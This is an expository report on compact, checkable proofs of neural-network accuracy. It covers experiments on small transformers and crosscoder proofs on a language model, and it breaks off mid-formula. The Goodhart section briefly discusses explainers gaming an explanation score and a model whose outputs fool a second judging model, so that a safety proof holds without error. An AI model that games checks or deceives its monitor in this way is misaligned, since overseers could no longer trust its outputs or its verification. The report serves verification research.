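# The cost of checkable explanations of AI models and the pressure to accept weaker checks

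## What a checkable explanation is and what checking it involves

A checkable explanation of an AI model describes how the model produces its outputs precisely enough for a procedure to test the description, so nobody has to trust its author. Most explanations of AI models can't be tested this way. A researcher describes what part of a model seems to do, and readers decide whether the description convinces them. Some researchers have tried to turn explanations into mathematical proofs about a model's behaviour, but so far this has worked only for very small models, because checking the proofs takes too much computation. Other tests need less computation but are more likely to let a false explanation pass.

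### Neural networks and mechanistic interpretability

The models in this report are neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input, such as a piece of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. Most of the calculation is multiplication and addition, and the numbers that the network multiplies by are its weights. A training procedure, not a person, sets the weights by adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are good. The calculation runs in layers. Each layer works on the numbers the previous layer produced, with simple nonlinear steps in between, such as replacing negative numbers with zero.

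Most language models are transformers, a design built around a step called attention. A transformer takes its input as a row of tokens, which are words, parts of words or numbers. For each position, attention computes a weight for every position it has access to, then combines information from those positions according to the weights.

A network's weights completely determine its behaviour, but a person learns almost nothing by reading them. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work back from the weights to an algorithm that a person can follow. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) does this for one-layer transformers trained to output the largest of a few whole numbers. In its explanation, attention gives much more weight to larger numbers, and the rest of the network copies whatever attention has selected.

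Explanations like this can be convincing but false. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe a case where two teams analysed the same algorithmic task and reached explanations that both looked valid but described contradictory mechanisms. They also cite work in which a plausible explanation turned out to match nothing inside the model. Such explanations lack faithfulness, which is a close match with the computation that the network performs.

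### From an explanation to a theorem

Proof is one way to test faithfulness. Gross and colleagues prove theorems about a network's accuracy, the share of a stated set of inputs on which it gives the right answer. An accuracy bound is a number *b* together with a proof that the accuracy is at least *b*. If the true accuracy is 99.9%, a bound of 99% is tight and a bound of 40% is loose. A bound of 0% is vacuous because it holds for every network.

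Each proof has two parts. One is a program, *C*, which takes a network's weights and returns a number. The other is an argument, *Q*, which shows that this number never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are:

*C*(*M′*) ≤ accuracy of *M′*, for every network *M′* of the given design.

Anyone can then run *C* on the weights of the actual network *M*. If *C* returns *b*, the accuracy of *M* is at least *b*. The argument *Q* is short compared with the list of weights, so the record of running *C* makes up nearly all of the proof. Gross and colleagues therefore measure proof length by the amount of computation *C* needs.

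The simplest check is brute force, which runs the network on every input in the set. *Compact Proofs* (Gibson, Gross and colleagues, 2024, talk slides) presents it as a program of a few lines that goes through all possible sequences, counts those on which the network's answer is the true maximum, and divides by the number of sequences. The result is obviously a valid bound because it is the accuracy itself. For the network in the example, it is 0.9973.

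An explanation makes possible a program that needs less computation than brute force, which treats every input as a separate case. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) describe how this works in a companion post to the paper, under the same title. The prover sorts the inputs into groups, finds an easily computed stand-in for the network's behaviour on each group, and bounds the worst that the network could do within the group. The prover uses knowledge of the mechanism to choose the groups. If the network's attention goes to the largest number and hardly anything else affects the output, the program does not need to try every arrangement of the smaller numbers.

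The program has to assume that the parts of the network the explanation leaves out take the values that most reduce accuracy. A false explanation therefore cannot produce a false theorem. It produces a low bound, because it leaves much of the real computation unexplained and the worst case over that part is bad. The checker has to trust *Q* and the arithmetic, but not the explanation or the person who proposed it. The worst-case assumption also lowers the bound for good explanations, since even a small unexplained remainder with no known pattern (structureless noise) reduces it.

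The proofs for these networks are "machine-checked" only in a limited sense. In the podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross told Filan that the team wrote its programs in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and argued for their validity with pen and paper. Anyone can repeat the computation, but the theorem is proved only on paper. Both parts could go into a proof assistant, which is software that verifies every step of a mathematical argument. A complete proof would also need to account for rounding in computer arithmetic.

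### Two costs and a baseline

A proof can be much easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633 requires a search, but confirming that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. Gross calls a proof "compact" if it is quick to check, however hard it was to find. The months a researcher spends studying a network do not count towards the proof's length, nor does the computation used to train auxiliary networks for the analysis.

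Gross told Filan that he first fixed the length of proof he wanted, then went through the network part by part, asking how much of its behaviour he could capture within that length. This search takes skilled labour, however little compute the check needs. Gross and colleagues add that any verification project has a high fixed cost, and that very few large software projects have ever gone through one. Separating the search from the check has one advantage for oversight, which is that a developer could pay for the search and an outside auditor would pay only for the check.

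Whether a proof is cheap depends on what the same money would buy without any understanding of the network. Suppose someone runs the network on half of the possible inputs. Every input not yet tried might be a failure, so the most that this can prove is an accuracy of 50%. More generally, let *N* be the number of inputs, *c* the cost of running the network once, *B* the budget and *a* the true accuracy. The best bound available without understanding is then

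*b* = min(*B* / (*cN*), *a*).

On a graph of proved accuracy against the compute needed for checking, this gives a line that rises straight from zero, then levels off at the true accuracy. To get the best bound, the prover runs only inputs that the network gets right. The work of picking them out counts as part of finding the proof. An explanation contributes something if it gives a point above this line.

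A network that reads four numbers between 0 and 63 has 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, and Gross estimates that checking them all by brute force takes a minute or a minute and a half. For a proof that needs a hundredth of that computation, the baseline is 1% accuracy. A proof of 40% accuracy that needs the same computation is far above the baseline, but 40% is still a loose bound for a network that is almost always right. Beating the baseline is thus a modest achievement, and more so as the inputs get longer. With twenty numbers there are about 10³⁶ possible inputs, so the baseline is practically zero for any feasible amount of computation, and every bound that is not vacuous beats it. For networks of practical size, the serious alternative to a proof is random sampling.

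### Standards from strict to weak

Proof is the strictest of several standards that a developer or overseer could apply. The table lists them from strictest to weakest.

| Standard | What the checker does | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Proof over all inputs | Runs the program *C* and verifies the argument *Q* | Accuracy on the stated inputs cannot be below the bound |
| Statistical guarantee | Runs the network on randomly drawn inputs | Accuracy is very probably close to the measured figure, for inputs drawn in the same way |
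| Mechanistic estimate | Computes a predicted average output from the weights, without running any inputs | The prediction was close wherever someone compared it with a measurement |
| Ablation test | Overwrites the parts that the explanation treats as unimportant | The behaviour survives those particular replacements |
| Features of a replacement network | Trains a more readable network to imitate part of the model, and interprets its units | The imitation is close on the inputs tried |
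| Plausible written account | Reads it | The reader found it convincing |

A statistical guarantee takes little computation because its precision depends on how many inputs the checker samples and hardly at all on how many exist. But it doesn't explain how the network works, so a network that nobody understands can pass. It also misses rare failures. If a network goes wrong on one input in a million, a sample of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of containing such an input.

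Mechanistic estimates use the weights but give no provable guarantee. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the work of Gross and colleagues, favours this approach. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes provable guarantees for large networks as "unworkable as a long-term goal".

Ablation is the check most similar to proof. Researchers usually replace the supposedly unimportant parts of the network with zeros, with their average values, or with values taken from other inputs, and then measure whether performance holds up. Even if it does, some other replacement could still break the behaviour. Gross and colleagues describe their own method as "pessimal ablation", which uses the worst possible replacement. If performance survives that replacement, it survives all the others too, so the method gives a proof.

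The most common replacement network is the sparse autoencoder. It takes the numbers inside one layer, expands them into a much longer list in which only a few entries are active at once, and reconstructs the original numbers from that list. Researchers then interpret the active entries as features, or concepts. They usually score the autoencoder on how accurately it reconstructs the numbers and how few entries are active. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that an entry can help the reconstruction yet have little effect on the model's output, so a good score does not show that the features matter to that output.

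Descriptions in ordinary language are at the bottom of the table. Gross's example is an early OpenAI project in which one language model wrote labels for the individual units of another. He praised the work but found it hard to say how far anyone should trust that the units do what their labels describe.

### Goodhart's law and the choice of theorem

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it. For example, a school that teaches to the test raises its scores without improving the learning those scores were meant to measure. The same can happen to any check on explanations, since a person or program under pressure to pass may find a way to pass without having the property the check was meant to show.

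Gross had worked in software verification, on proofs about the encryption code behind secure web connections. At first he wanted proofs about neural networks for their own sake, but they were very hard to get, and the project turned into a way of grading explanations. He was thinking of future AI systems, which may produce more explanations of other AI systems than humans could review. A powerful optimiser will exploit any weakness in its target, so he wanted a target that it could not satisfy by cheating.

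The cheats he worried about are simple. If the score rewards only faithfulness, as he thought causal scrubbing (an elaborate form of ablation test) did, the whole network gets full marks as an explanation of itself. If the score also penalises the number of parts, an explainer can propose a single part that runs the whole network. If the aim is instead the shortest description of what the network computes, "it outputs the maximum" may be correct without explaining how the network does it.

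Scoring a proof on both the tightness of its bound and the computation needed to check it rules out these approaches. Brute force gives a perfect bound but saves no computation, while the claim that accuracy is at least 0% needs no computation but is uninformative. To do well on both measures, an explainer has to find regularities in the weights that let one calculation stand in for many. The companion post claims only that this score "avoids trivial Goodharting". Less trivial kinds remain possible, and the obvious place to look for them is the theorem itself.

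A proof establishes only what its theorem states, so a proof of high average accuracy does not rule out disastrous answers on a handful of inputs. Gross replied that his proofs already divide the inputs into cases, so a prover can give the dangerous cases more weight without changing the method, though the bounds may get much worse. A harder problem is that nobody has a formal definition of safe behaviour to put into a theorem. As a proxy, Gross suggested proving that a second model, shown the first model's output, would judge it harmless. However, a network whose outputs fool the second model would satisfy that theorem, and the proof would contain no error. Filan pressed him on this gap between output that looks good and output that is good.

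Gross answered that a sufficiently compact proof reduces the danger because it exposes the main reasons why the output looks good, and a person or an automated translator could then check whether those reasons are sound. He also argued that proving a modest property can rule out a lot. If a web browser provably never prints a document unless the user clicks "print", then no attacker can run arbitrary code in it, since such code could print. The example is persuasive, but it depends on a property that someone can state exactly, and "looks harmless to another model" is much less precise. Reading the reasons off the proof would also require proofs far more compact than anyone has for a large model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list even finding informative bounds at that scale as an open problem.

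A proof removes the need to trust the explainer, but people still have to choose the right theorem. Every weaker standard in the table also requires that choice and leaves more to take on trust, but it takes fewer resources. What resources does checking take, and does that change which standard people accept?

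## Proof experiments on small trained transformers

The clearest measurements of how much computation checking takes come from networks small enough to check by brute force. Brute force gives the true accuracy, so a researcher can see how much of it a proof that uses less computation fails to establish. Gross and colleagues ran the main experiment of this kind on 151 transformers that pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63.

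### What the networks learned

Each network has one layer with one attention head (a single copy of the attention step) and no other nonlinear part. It has a width of 32, so it represents every number as a list of 32 values, and it has 8,320 weights. The 151 networks share a design and a task and differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the training examples. Training used 384,000 random sequences for each network, less than 2.5% of the 16.8 million possible ones. On average, the trained networks answer 99.92% of all possible sequences correctly.

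In a network this simple, a researcher can multiply out the weights into a few tables. The attention table shows how strongly the last position, where the network produces its answer, attends to each number. The copying table shows how attending to a number changes the scores of the 64 possible answers. The network outputs the answer with the highest score. A third table shows how the last number affects those scores directly, without attention. Two small tables show the effects of position.

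Gross and colleagues worked out the algorithm (attend more to larger numbers, then copy) from one network and confirmed it with summary statistics on all 151. Each step up in size multiplies a number's attention by about 3.4, almost regardless of the last number, so 50 gets about 480 times as much attention as 45. The copying fails for numbers below about 7, but the largest number is that small in only about 0.01% of sequences. Position hardly matters. When the team set its effect on attention to zero, average accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993.

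### How understanding removes cases

The team wrote 102 proof strategies: brute force, one "cubic" proof and 100 variants of a "sub-cubic" proof. "Cubic" and "sub-cubic" describe how the number of cases grows with the size of the vocabulary, the set of 64 possible numbers.

The cubic proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. In the sequence 12, 50, 31, 7, the largest number is 50 and the last is 7. The proof replaces this sequence with simpler ones that keep 50 and 7 and use only one other number as filler, such as 12, 50, 12, 7 and 31, 50, 31, 7. Gross and colleagues prove that if a network of this design answers all the simpler sequences correctly, it also answers the original correctly. Roughly, a mixture of 12s and 31s cannot distort the network's output more than the worse of the two could alone. The proof also has to limit how much attention can go to the filler.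 If the worst case allowed all of it to go there, the bound would be 0%, because the network can't output the largest number without attending to it.

The program also assumes the least favourable order of the numbers. That leaves about 64³, or 262,144, combinations of largest, last and filler number. For each one, the program looks up values in the tables instead of running the network. So far the proof has used only two parts of the explanation, that the network splits into tables and that position hardly matters.

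A sub-cubic proof can't check every combination of three numbers. It has to work with the 4,096 pairs instead, which it does by relying on the rest of the explanation. Since small numbers get so little attention, the program can treat all fillers that lie far enough below the largest number as one group and assume the most harmful copying effect found in that group. It counts a sequence as a failure if the runner-up is too close to the largest number for this to work. Suppose the program needed a gap of at least five everywhere. Then at most (60/64)⁴ of the sequences, or 77%, could count as correct, even if the network answered all of them correctly.

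Working with pairs causes another loss, which the team reduces with what it calls the "mean+diff" trick. Suppose the correct answer's lead over a wrong answer is the sum of two terms, *f* and *g*. Both depend on a number *y*, and *g* also varies a little with another number *z*. The network is right if the sum is positive. Here is a made-up example with two possible values of *y*:

| *y* | *f* | *g*, depending on *z* | Average of *g* | Smallest possible *f* + *g* |
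|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 9 or 11 | 10 | 9 |
| B | 12 | −2 or 2 | 0 | 10 |

The lead is never below 9. A program that minimises the two terms separately takes *f* = 0 from the first row and *g* = −2 from the second, which gives a bound of −2. That bound can't rule out a wrong answer, even though the two values can't occur together, because *y* would have to be both A and B. The trick is to subtract the average of *g* from *g* and add it to *f* before minimising. The first term is then 10 or 12, so its minimum is 10. The second term is now the deviation of *g* from its average, which is at worst −2, so the bound on the lead becomes 8. In the actual proofs, *f* also depends on a third variable, and the trick gives a bound without checking every combination of the three. It works when *g* depends strongly on one variable and weakly on the other, and the prover knows where that holds only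 from studying the network.

### What each saving costs in accuracy

The table gives average results over the 151 networks. Gross and colleagues round operation counts to the nearest power of two.

| Proof | Operations to check | Proved accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.9531 | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | 2²¹ | 0.349 | 2¹³ |
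| Sub-cubic, simplified attention table | 2²² | 0.675 | 2¹² |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention and direct tables | 2²¹ | 0.610 | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, cheapest treatment of attention | 2²¹ | 0.316 | 2¹² |
| Sub-cubic, cheapest treatment of attention and direct tables | 2²¹ | 0.283 | 2¹³ |

Moving from brute force to the cubic proof cuts the computation by a factor of 2²², about 4 million, and lowers the proved accuracy by 4.6 percentage points. With the cubic proof's computation, brute force could cover only about four of the 16.8 million sequences. Moving from the cubic proof to the best sub-cubic proof cuts the computation by another factor of about 16 and lowers the proved accuracy by another 25 points. On average, each halving of the computation lowers the proved accuracy by 0.2 points in the first step and 6.3 points in the second, about 30 times as much.

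The factor of 4 million probably overstates the cubic proof's advantage over brute force. The brute-force figure is about 8 million operations per sequence, but running a network with 8,320 weights once on four numbers should need fewer than 100,000. A more efficient brute-force program would reduce the factor to tens of thousands. Even then, the first saving would weaken the proven bound far less, relative to the compute saved, than the second.

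The variants in the table that use the least computation save work on the attention and direct tables, but the program still has to multiply out the copying table in full, and that step now accounts for much of the computation. Gross and colleagues found no efficient way to bound the copying table, which they attribute to not understanding how the weights implement copying. These variants therefore give up more than half of the proved accuracy with no visible saving in total operations. One variant, which handles the direct table with a standard matrix approximation and a crude bound on what it leaves out, proves an accuracy of 0.0000034, or about 57 sequences.

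The mean+diff trick, by contrast, doubles the bound from 0.349 to 0.702 with no measurable increase in computation. So a bound is sometimes loose because the prover has not found the best way to use what is already known about the network, rather than because the network is poorly understood.

### Measuring what a proof leaves unexplained

The last column of the table, unexplained dimensionality, is the team's measure of how much understanding a proof uses. It is the number of free values still needed to describe the network's behaviour if the structure the proof relies on is correct. Brute force uses no structure, so the description needs 64 scores for each of 64⁴ sequences, or 64⁵ = 2³⁰ values. The cubic proof relies on the network's structure but leaves the contents of the five tables unexplained. Together the tables have 12,800 entries, which fits the reported figure of 2¹⁴.

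Proofs that take less compute generally leave fewer dimensions unexplained. Gross and colleagues call this relation "suggestive", and nearly all of the drop in the table comes between the brute-force proof and the cubic proof. Among the sub-cubic proofs, the number of unexplained dimensions does not track the bound. The proofs with bounds of 0.702 and 0.349 both leave about 2¹³ dimensions unexplained.

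Faithfulness is separate from the amount of explanation. Some sub-cubic proofs replace the attention table with its single strongest pattern, in which attention rises steadily with the size of the number. This pattern is on average about 620 times as strong as the next one, but the ratio varies between networks, and the simplification is more faithful when the ratio is higher. For a given type of proof, networks with higher ratios tend to get tighter bounds. The ratio accounts for 41% of the variation in the bound (R² = 0.41) in the group of proofs with the clearest trend, and for 22% to 42% in the same group at other input sizes. An increase of 100 in the ratio goes with about 2 extra percentage points of proved accuracy. A good test of explanations should show a trend in this direction, but most of the variation has other causes. The team also compared networks that happened to differ,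 rather than deliberately varying faithfulness.

Across different types of proof, the opposite is true, and proofs that use more understanding of the network have worse bounds. The explanation given is that understanding is used to compress the description of the network, which loses detail. A higher faithfulness score is therefore meaningful only when comparing proofs that require similar amounts of computation.

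### Longer inputs

Brute force was feasible only for inputs of up to four numbers. Gross and colleagues reused the strategies on another 604 networks with longer inputs and, in one case, a larger vocabulary. They estimated the true accuracy of these networks by sampling.

| Input | Brute-force operations | Cubic operations | Cubic bound | Sub-cubic bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 numbers from 64 | 2⁴⁷ | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 70.2% |
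| 5 numbers from 64 | 2⁵⁴ | 2²⁶ | 94.1% | 70.5% |
| 10 numbers from 64 | 2⁸⁶ | 2²⁸ | 91.4% | 67.4% |
| 10 numbers from 128 | 2⁹⁶ | 2³¹ | 88.2% | 62.2% |
| 20 numbers from 64 | 2¹⁴⁸ | 2²⁹ | 88.4% | 56.1% |

With twenty numbers, brute force would take about 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3, while the cubic proof runs in under two minutes. This is the study's strongest result, because an explanation yields a useful guarantee about more inputs than anyone could check one by one. The bound gets looser as inputs get longer. For twenty numbers, it is about 11 points below the model's accuracy, which sampling estimates at 99.5%. For four numbers, the gap is less than 5 points.

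However, longer inputs test only one kind of scaling. The networks still have a single attention layer, and their task still has an exactly defined right answer.

### Modular addition and a nonlinear layer

Most transformers have a second component in each layer, a multilayer perceptron (MLP). It multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting value, and multiplies by a second matrix. Each value between the two matrices belongs to one neuron. The networks in the maximum experiment have no MLP, but Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to include one in a compact proof in *Modular addition without black-boxes*.

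One experiment used 151 one-layer transformers, each with an MLP of 512 neurons, trained to add two numbers modulo 59. This is like adding hours on a 59-hour clock, where 40 + 30 = 11. The attention is fixed, with half going to each number, so the MLP is the only nonlinear part. Each network trained for 10,000 passes over the training pairs, which was enough to get all 3,481 possible pairs right.

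Earlier researchers had worked out most of the algorithm. The network represents a number *a* as a point on a circle at angle *ka*, for a few values of *k* called frequencies. Averaging the points for *a* and *b* gives a point in the direction *k*(*a* + *b*)/2, or its opposite. The MLP then has to double this angle to get *k*(*a* + *b*). The earlier researchers had established the doubling by brute force, running every input through the MLP, but did not know how the neurons did it.

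Yip and colleagues found that the neurons approximate an integral. Nearly every neuron works mainly at one frequency and has an input angle φ, and its output angle is almost exactly 2φ. At each frequency, the angles are spread roughly evenly around the circle. For a candidate answer *c*, the sum over the neurons is then close to

∫ ReLU[cos(*k*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)] cos(*kc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

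where φ runs over the full circle and ReLU is the function that replaces negative values with zero. The right-hand side is largest when *c* is the correct sum. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve, as in the usual schoolbook approximation of an integral.

The proof then bounds the error from each rectangle. The team first separates out a linear part that is easy to handle, which leaves a curve whose slope is never steeper than 2. Within a narrow rectangle, the curve therefore can't move far from the rectangle's height. Adding up the largest possible errors takes one pass over the neurons, plus a correction for output angles that aren't exactly 2φ. The resulting bound doesn't depend on *a*, *b* or *c*, so it holds for all inputs. The computation needed to check it grows linearly with the number of weights in the MLP, whereas brute force multiplies that number by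 the 3,481 possible inputs.

The bound limits the error in the MLP's output relative to the average size of the integral, but it does not guarantee that the network adds correctly. A bound of 1 or more would be vacuous. In the network the team studied most closely, the proved limits for the four frequencies are 0.70, 0.49, 0.54 and 0.48, while the actual errors are 0.05, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.03, so each limit is more than ten times the actual error. Yip and colleagues attribute most of the difference to errors that partly cancel where rectangles overlap in one place and leave a gap next to it. The team knows no efficient way to calculate how much they cancel.

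The explanation fits most of the 151 networks. In 100 of them, every neuron has the same main frequency on its input and output sides, as the explanation requires, and the team calculated bounds for those networks. The 100 networks contain 358 combinations of network and frequency. In 295 of these (82%), the measured errors are small, and the median proved bound is 0.40, compared with 0.85 for a naive bound that doesn't use the integral.

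Yip and colleagues also corrected the accepted account of the algorithm. The formula earlier researchers had proposed for these networks explains 86% of the variation in the answer scores, while a formula associated with a different algorithm explains 98%. They traced the difference to weak secondary frequencies in the neurons, at twice the main frequency, which help the network on inputs where the main mechanism gives almost no signal.

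### Composing permutations

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, returned to accuracy bounds, using a task for which two earlier teams had published different explanations. A permutation is a rearrangement of a set of objects, and five objects have 120 permutations. The network is given two of these and must name the permutation that results from applying one after the other. The team trained 100 networks with one hidden layer, and each gets all 14,400 pairs right.

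One of the earlier explanations is based on the observation that each neuron responds the same way to all the permutations within certain families. Wu and colleagues turned this explanation into a checking program, but the program could guarantee only 0% accuracy for every network. The observation is correct, but it leaves out too much about how the neurons combine. The program has to assume the worst case for everything left out, and in that case the network fails.

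Their own explanation adds this missing structure. In the simplest case, the network represents the five objects as five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four-dimensional space, and each permutation as a movement that rearranges the points. The neurons come in sets that cover all pairs of points. A network that followed this scheme perfectly would perform equally well on every pair of permutations, so if it got one pair right, it would get them all right by the same margin. The checking program builds this idealised network from the real weights and runs it once. For each pair of permutations, it calculates how far the real network's scores could be from the ideal ones, and counts the pair as correct if that distance is smaller than the margin.

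The program proves an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks and proves nothing for roughly half. The average proven bound is 50.4%. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that many of these networks depart from the explanation, either because some pairs of points have no neurons or because a quantity that should be the same across a set of neurons varies. Among the 55% of networks without such defects, the average bound is 91.7%. The team looked for the defects after seeing which networks had failed, so this average describes the networks that the explanation fits and isn't an estimate of how often it will fit.

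The program saves little computation. In theory, it is faster than brute force by a factor that grows with the number of permutations, here 120, but in practice it is only about three times faster, taking 0.75 seconds on average compared with 2.20. In 0.75 seconds, brute force could check about a third of the pairs, which would prove an accuracy of about 34%. The average bound of 50.4% is only modestly better than that, though the advantage is large for networks that the explanation fits. For networks with a bound of 0%, the explanation is worse than having none.

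Wu and colleagues point out that a low bound can mean either that the explanation is wrong or incomplete, or that its translation into a program was more pessimistic than necessary. They concede that an overly pessimistic translation could partly account for the 0% they obtained from the earlier explanation. A tight bound doesn't have this ambiguity. The team still learned from the failures which networks it had not understood.

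In the maximum experiment, a proof based on one network worked for all 151, with cubic bounds that differed by only about a percentage point. In the two follow-ups, the explanation fits only 66% of the networks for modular addition and 55% for permutations, even though the networks within each experiment share a design and a task. Someone who retrains a network may therefore need a new explanation as well as a new check.

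### From toy tasks to a language model

In all three experiments, people wrote the proofs by hand for one design and one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes this as the key bottleneck and proposes a way around it. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it reconstructs the numbers in many layers of a network from a single list of features. If a general procedure could turn any crosscoder into a proof, researchers would only need to train a crosscoder for each new model.

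The proposed proof works through the model one layer at a time. At each layer, it multiplies the error from the previous layer by the most that the current layer could amplify it, then adds the new error from describing the current layer in terms of features. Part of this new error comes from interactions between features, because the proof describes each neuron by its strongest feature alone and treats the influence of all the others as error. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature makes up on average only 30% of a neuron's total feature input. Penalizing the other features during training raised this share to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction quality, and to 80% with a 20% increase in reconstruction error.

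The researchers tested the procedure on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. The bounds are non-vacuous within a single MLP layer but vacuous for the whole model. The whole-model proof is also incomplete, because the researchers have only partly dealt with attention and have not yet dealt with layer normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers between components. They present the procedure as working "in principle".

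The 33-million-parameter model has about 4,000 times as many weights as the networks that find the largest of four numbers. The researchers also tried the penalty on other language models, including a TinyStories model with 124 million parameters and the Pythia family, whose sizes span three orders of magnitude. They found a similar trade-off between the strongest feature's share and reconstruction error, but no useful bound for a whole model. Useful accuracy bounds for a complete network still exist only for single-layer designs. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) reports that automated solvers have checked a circuit in a network the size of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, but only on 1,280 fixed prompts.

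The theorem also changes for a language model. No formula defines the right continuation of a story, so the crosscoder proof is about the model's average error on its training data. Brute force then means running the model once over a finite collection of text, which the developer has already done during training. The brute-force alternative to the cubic proof for twenty numbers needed an astronomical amount of computation, but on a fixed dataset brute force is a practical and exact alternative to a proof based on an explanation.

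The toy experiments establish that understanding a network reduces the compute needed to prove things about it. For the same network, a proof that uses its structure takes thousands of times less compute than brute force, while an explanation that misses the structure yields nothing. The experiments can't establish that this holds in larger models, since every successful case is a tiny network that researchers trained on a task with a known mathematical solution. The evidence also comes from one circle of collaborators, because Jason Gross is an author of all three toy studies and a contact author for the crosscoder work.

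Gross and colleagues leave scaling as an open question and argue that difficulties with proofs come from difficulties in understanding networks. If so, bounds should improve as interpretability does. But the leftover errors compound from one component to the next in a worst-case calculation, and Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation for why these errors stay small in practice. In that case, better interpretability would not be enough to tighten the bounds.

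## Calculations of how bounds loosen and costs grow

The table of attention scores in the maximum-finding networks, with 64 rows and 64 columns, is small enough to show exactly how leftover errors loosen a bound. Singular value decomposition splits the table into a sum of simple patterns, each with a singular value that measures its strength. Gross and colleagues found that the strongest pattern, in which attention rises steadily with a number's size, has a singular value of about 7,800, and the next has one of about 13.

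### Harmless noise in the attention table

Gross told Filan that he thinks the network performs better if the strongest pattern replaces the whole table. By the usual standards of interpretability, the rest of the table therefore does nothing, but a proof still has to show this for every input. Gross compared this to explaining how a person grows. A complete explanation would have to cover the growth processes and also show that no molecule in the body acts like a lethal poison.

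The network stores the attention table as four smaller matrices, and multiplying them together to get the table takes more work than reading them once. To avoid that work, Gross and colleagues removed the strongest patterns from each matrix and calculated the effect of those patterns exactly. The structureless noise is the product of the four leftover matrices, whose entries look like random draws from a bell curve.

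The noise could cause an error only by raising one number's score relative to another's, so the quantity to bound is the largest difference between two entries in the same row of the leftover table. In the network the team examined most closely, this difference is 1.85. On the same scale, one step up in a number's size adds about 7 to its score, so the largest difference equals about a quarter of a step. The table below lists the bounds different methods can prove on this quantity, where *v* is the size of the vocabulary (64) and *d* is the width of the network (32). The last column is calculated from the team's figures.

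| Method | Work grows as | Bound on the noise | Steps of size it could cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices and look | *v*²*d* | 1.85 (exact) | 0.3 |
| Compare row entries after multiplying some of the matrices | *vd*² | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Largest singular value of the whole product | *vd*² | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Largest singular value of each matrix, multiplied together | *vd*² | 43 | 6 |
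| Compare row entries one matrix at a time | *vd* | 97 | 14 |
| Overall size (Frobenius norm) of each matrix, multiplied together | *vd* | 2,732 | 390 |

The last three methods treat the matrices separately, and their bounds are between 23 and about 1,500 times the true value. With a bound of 97, the program has to allow for noise that cancels a lead of 14 steps, so it can verify the attention only if the largest number exceeds every smaller one in the sequence by at least 14. This is true of about 40% of sequences. The proofs that handle attention this way establish an average accuracy of 0.316, which is consistent with that share. With a bound of 2,732, the program could verify nothing, because no two numbers in the vocabulary are more than 63 steps apart. The main text of the paper calls the bound on performance from this kind of approximation "trivial", which is true of the cruder method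 but not of the better one, which still proves about 30%.

### The worst case and the typical case

A simplified calculation, not taken from the paper, illustrates where such large gaps come from. It uses *m* square matrices of width *d*, each filled at random with +1s and −1s. An entry in the product of two of them is a sum of *d* terms, each +1 or −1. Every further matrix multiplies the number of terms by *d*, so an entry in the product of all *m* is a sum of *d*^(*m*−1) terms.

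If all the terms have the same sign, the entry has size *d*^(*m*−1). With random signs, most of them cancel. The terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up, and the typical size of the sum is the square root of the number of terms. Dividing the worst case by the typical case gives

*d*^(*m*−1) / *d*^((*m*−1)/2) = *d*^((*m*−1)/2).

For four matrices, the ratio is about 181 at width 32 and about 33,000 at width 1,024, which is still narrow for a language model. Each additional matrix multiplies the ratio by the square root of the width, which is 32 at width 1,024.

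A checker who knows only that every entry has size 1 must allow for the worst case, because matrices filled with +1s also fit that description. Knowing each matrix's largest singular value gives a tighter bound, since this value is about 2√*d* for a big random-sign matrix but *d* for a matrix of +1s. Multiplying the largest singular values of four random-sign matrices gives a bound that exceeds the typical entry of their product by a factor of 16√*d*, or about 90 at width 32 and 512 at width 1,024. This ratio grows much more slowly with width than the worst-case ratio, but it still doubles with each further matrix. Calculating the singular values also takes roughly as much work as multiplying the matrices, which the checker wanted to avoid.

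The noise in the trained network has some structure and is not purely random. When Gross and colleagues replaced the entries of the four leftover matrices with random values of the same general size, the largest row difference averaged about 1.31. The trained network's 1.85 is about four standard deviations higher. The team suspects that the structure comes from the training data. When the largest number in a sequence is high, the runner-up tends to be further below it, so training puts less pressure on the network to keep the noise small there. Using the typical value for random noise would have underestimated the real noise by about 30%. That error would not matter for a quantity worth a quarter of a step, but only the exact calculation shows that the error is this small.

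### Nonlinear steps between the matrices

Filan asked why the checker doesn't just multiply the matrices out. Gross agreed that this doesn't take much computation, even in a large network. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a width of 1,024, the last multiplication takes about 2.6 trillion steps, which a single modern graphics processor can do in seconds. The method fails when the network has nonlinear steps between the matrices.

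Consider an MLP layer with input matrix *W*₁, output matrix *W*₂ and the ReLU function between them. For a given input *x*, the layer computes

*W*₂ *D*(*x*) *W*₁ *x*,

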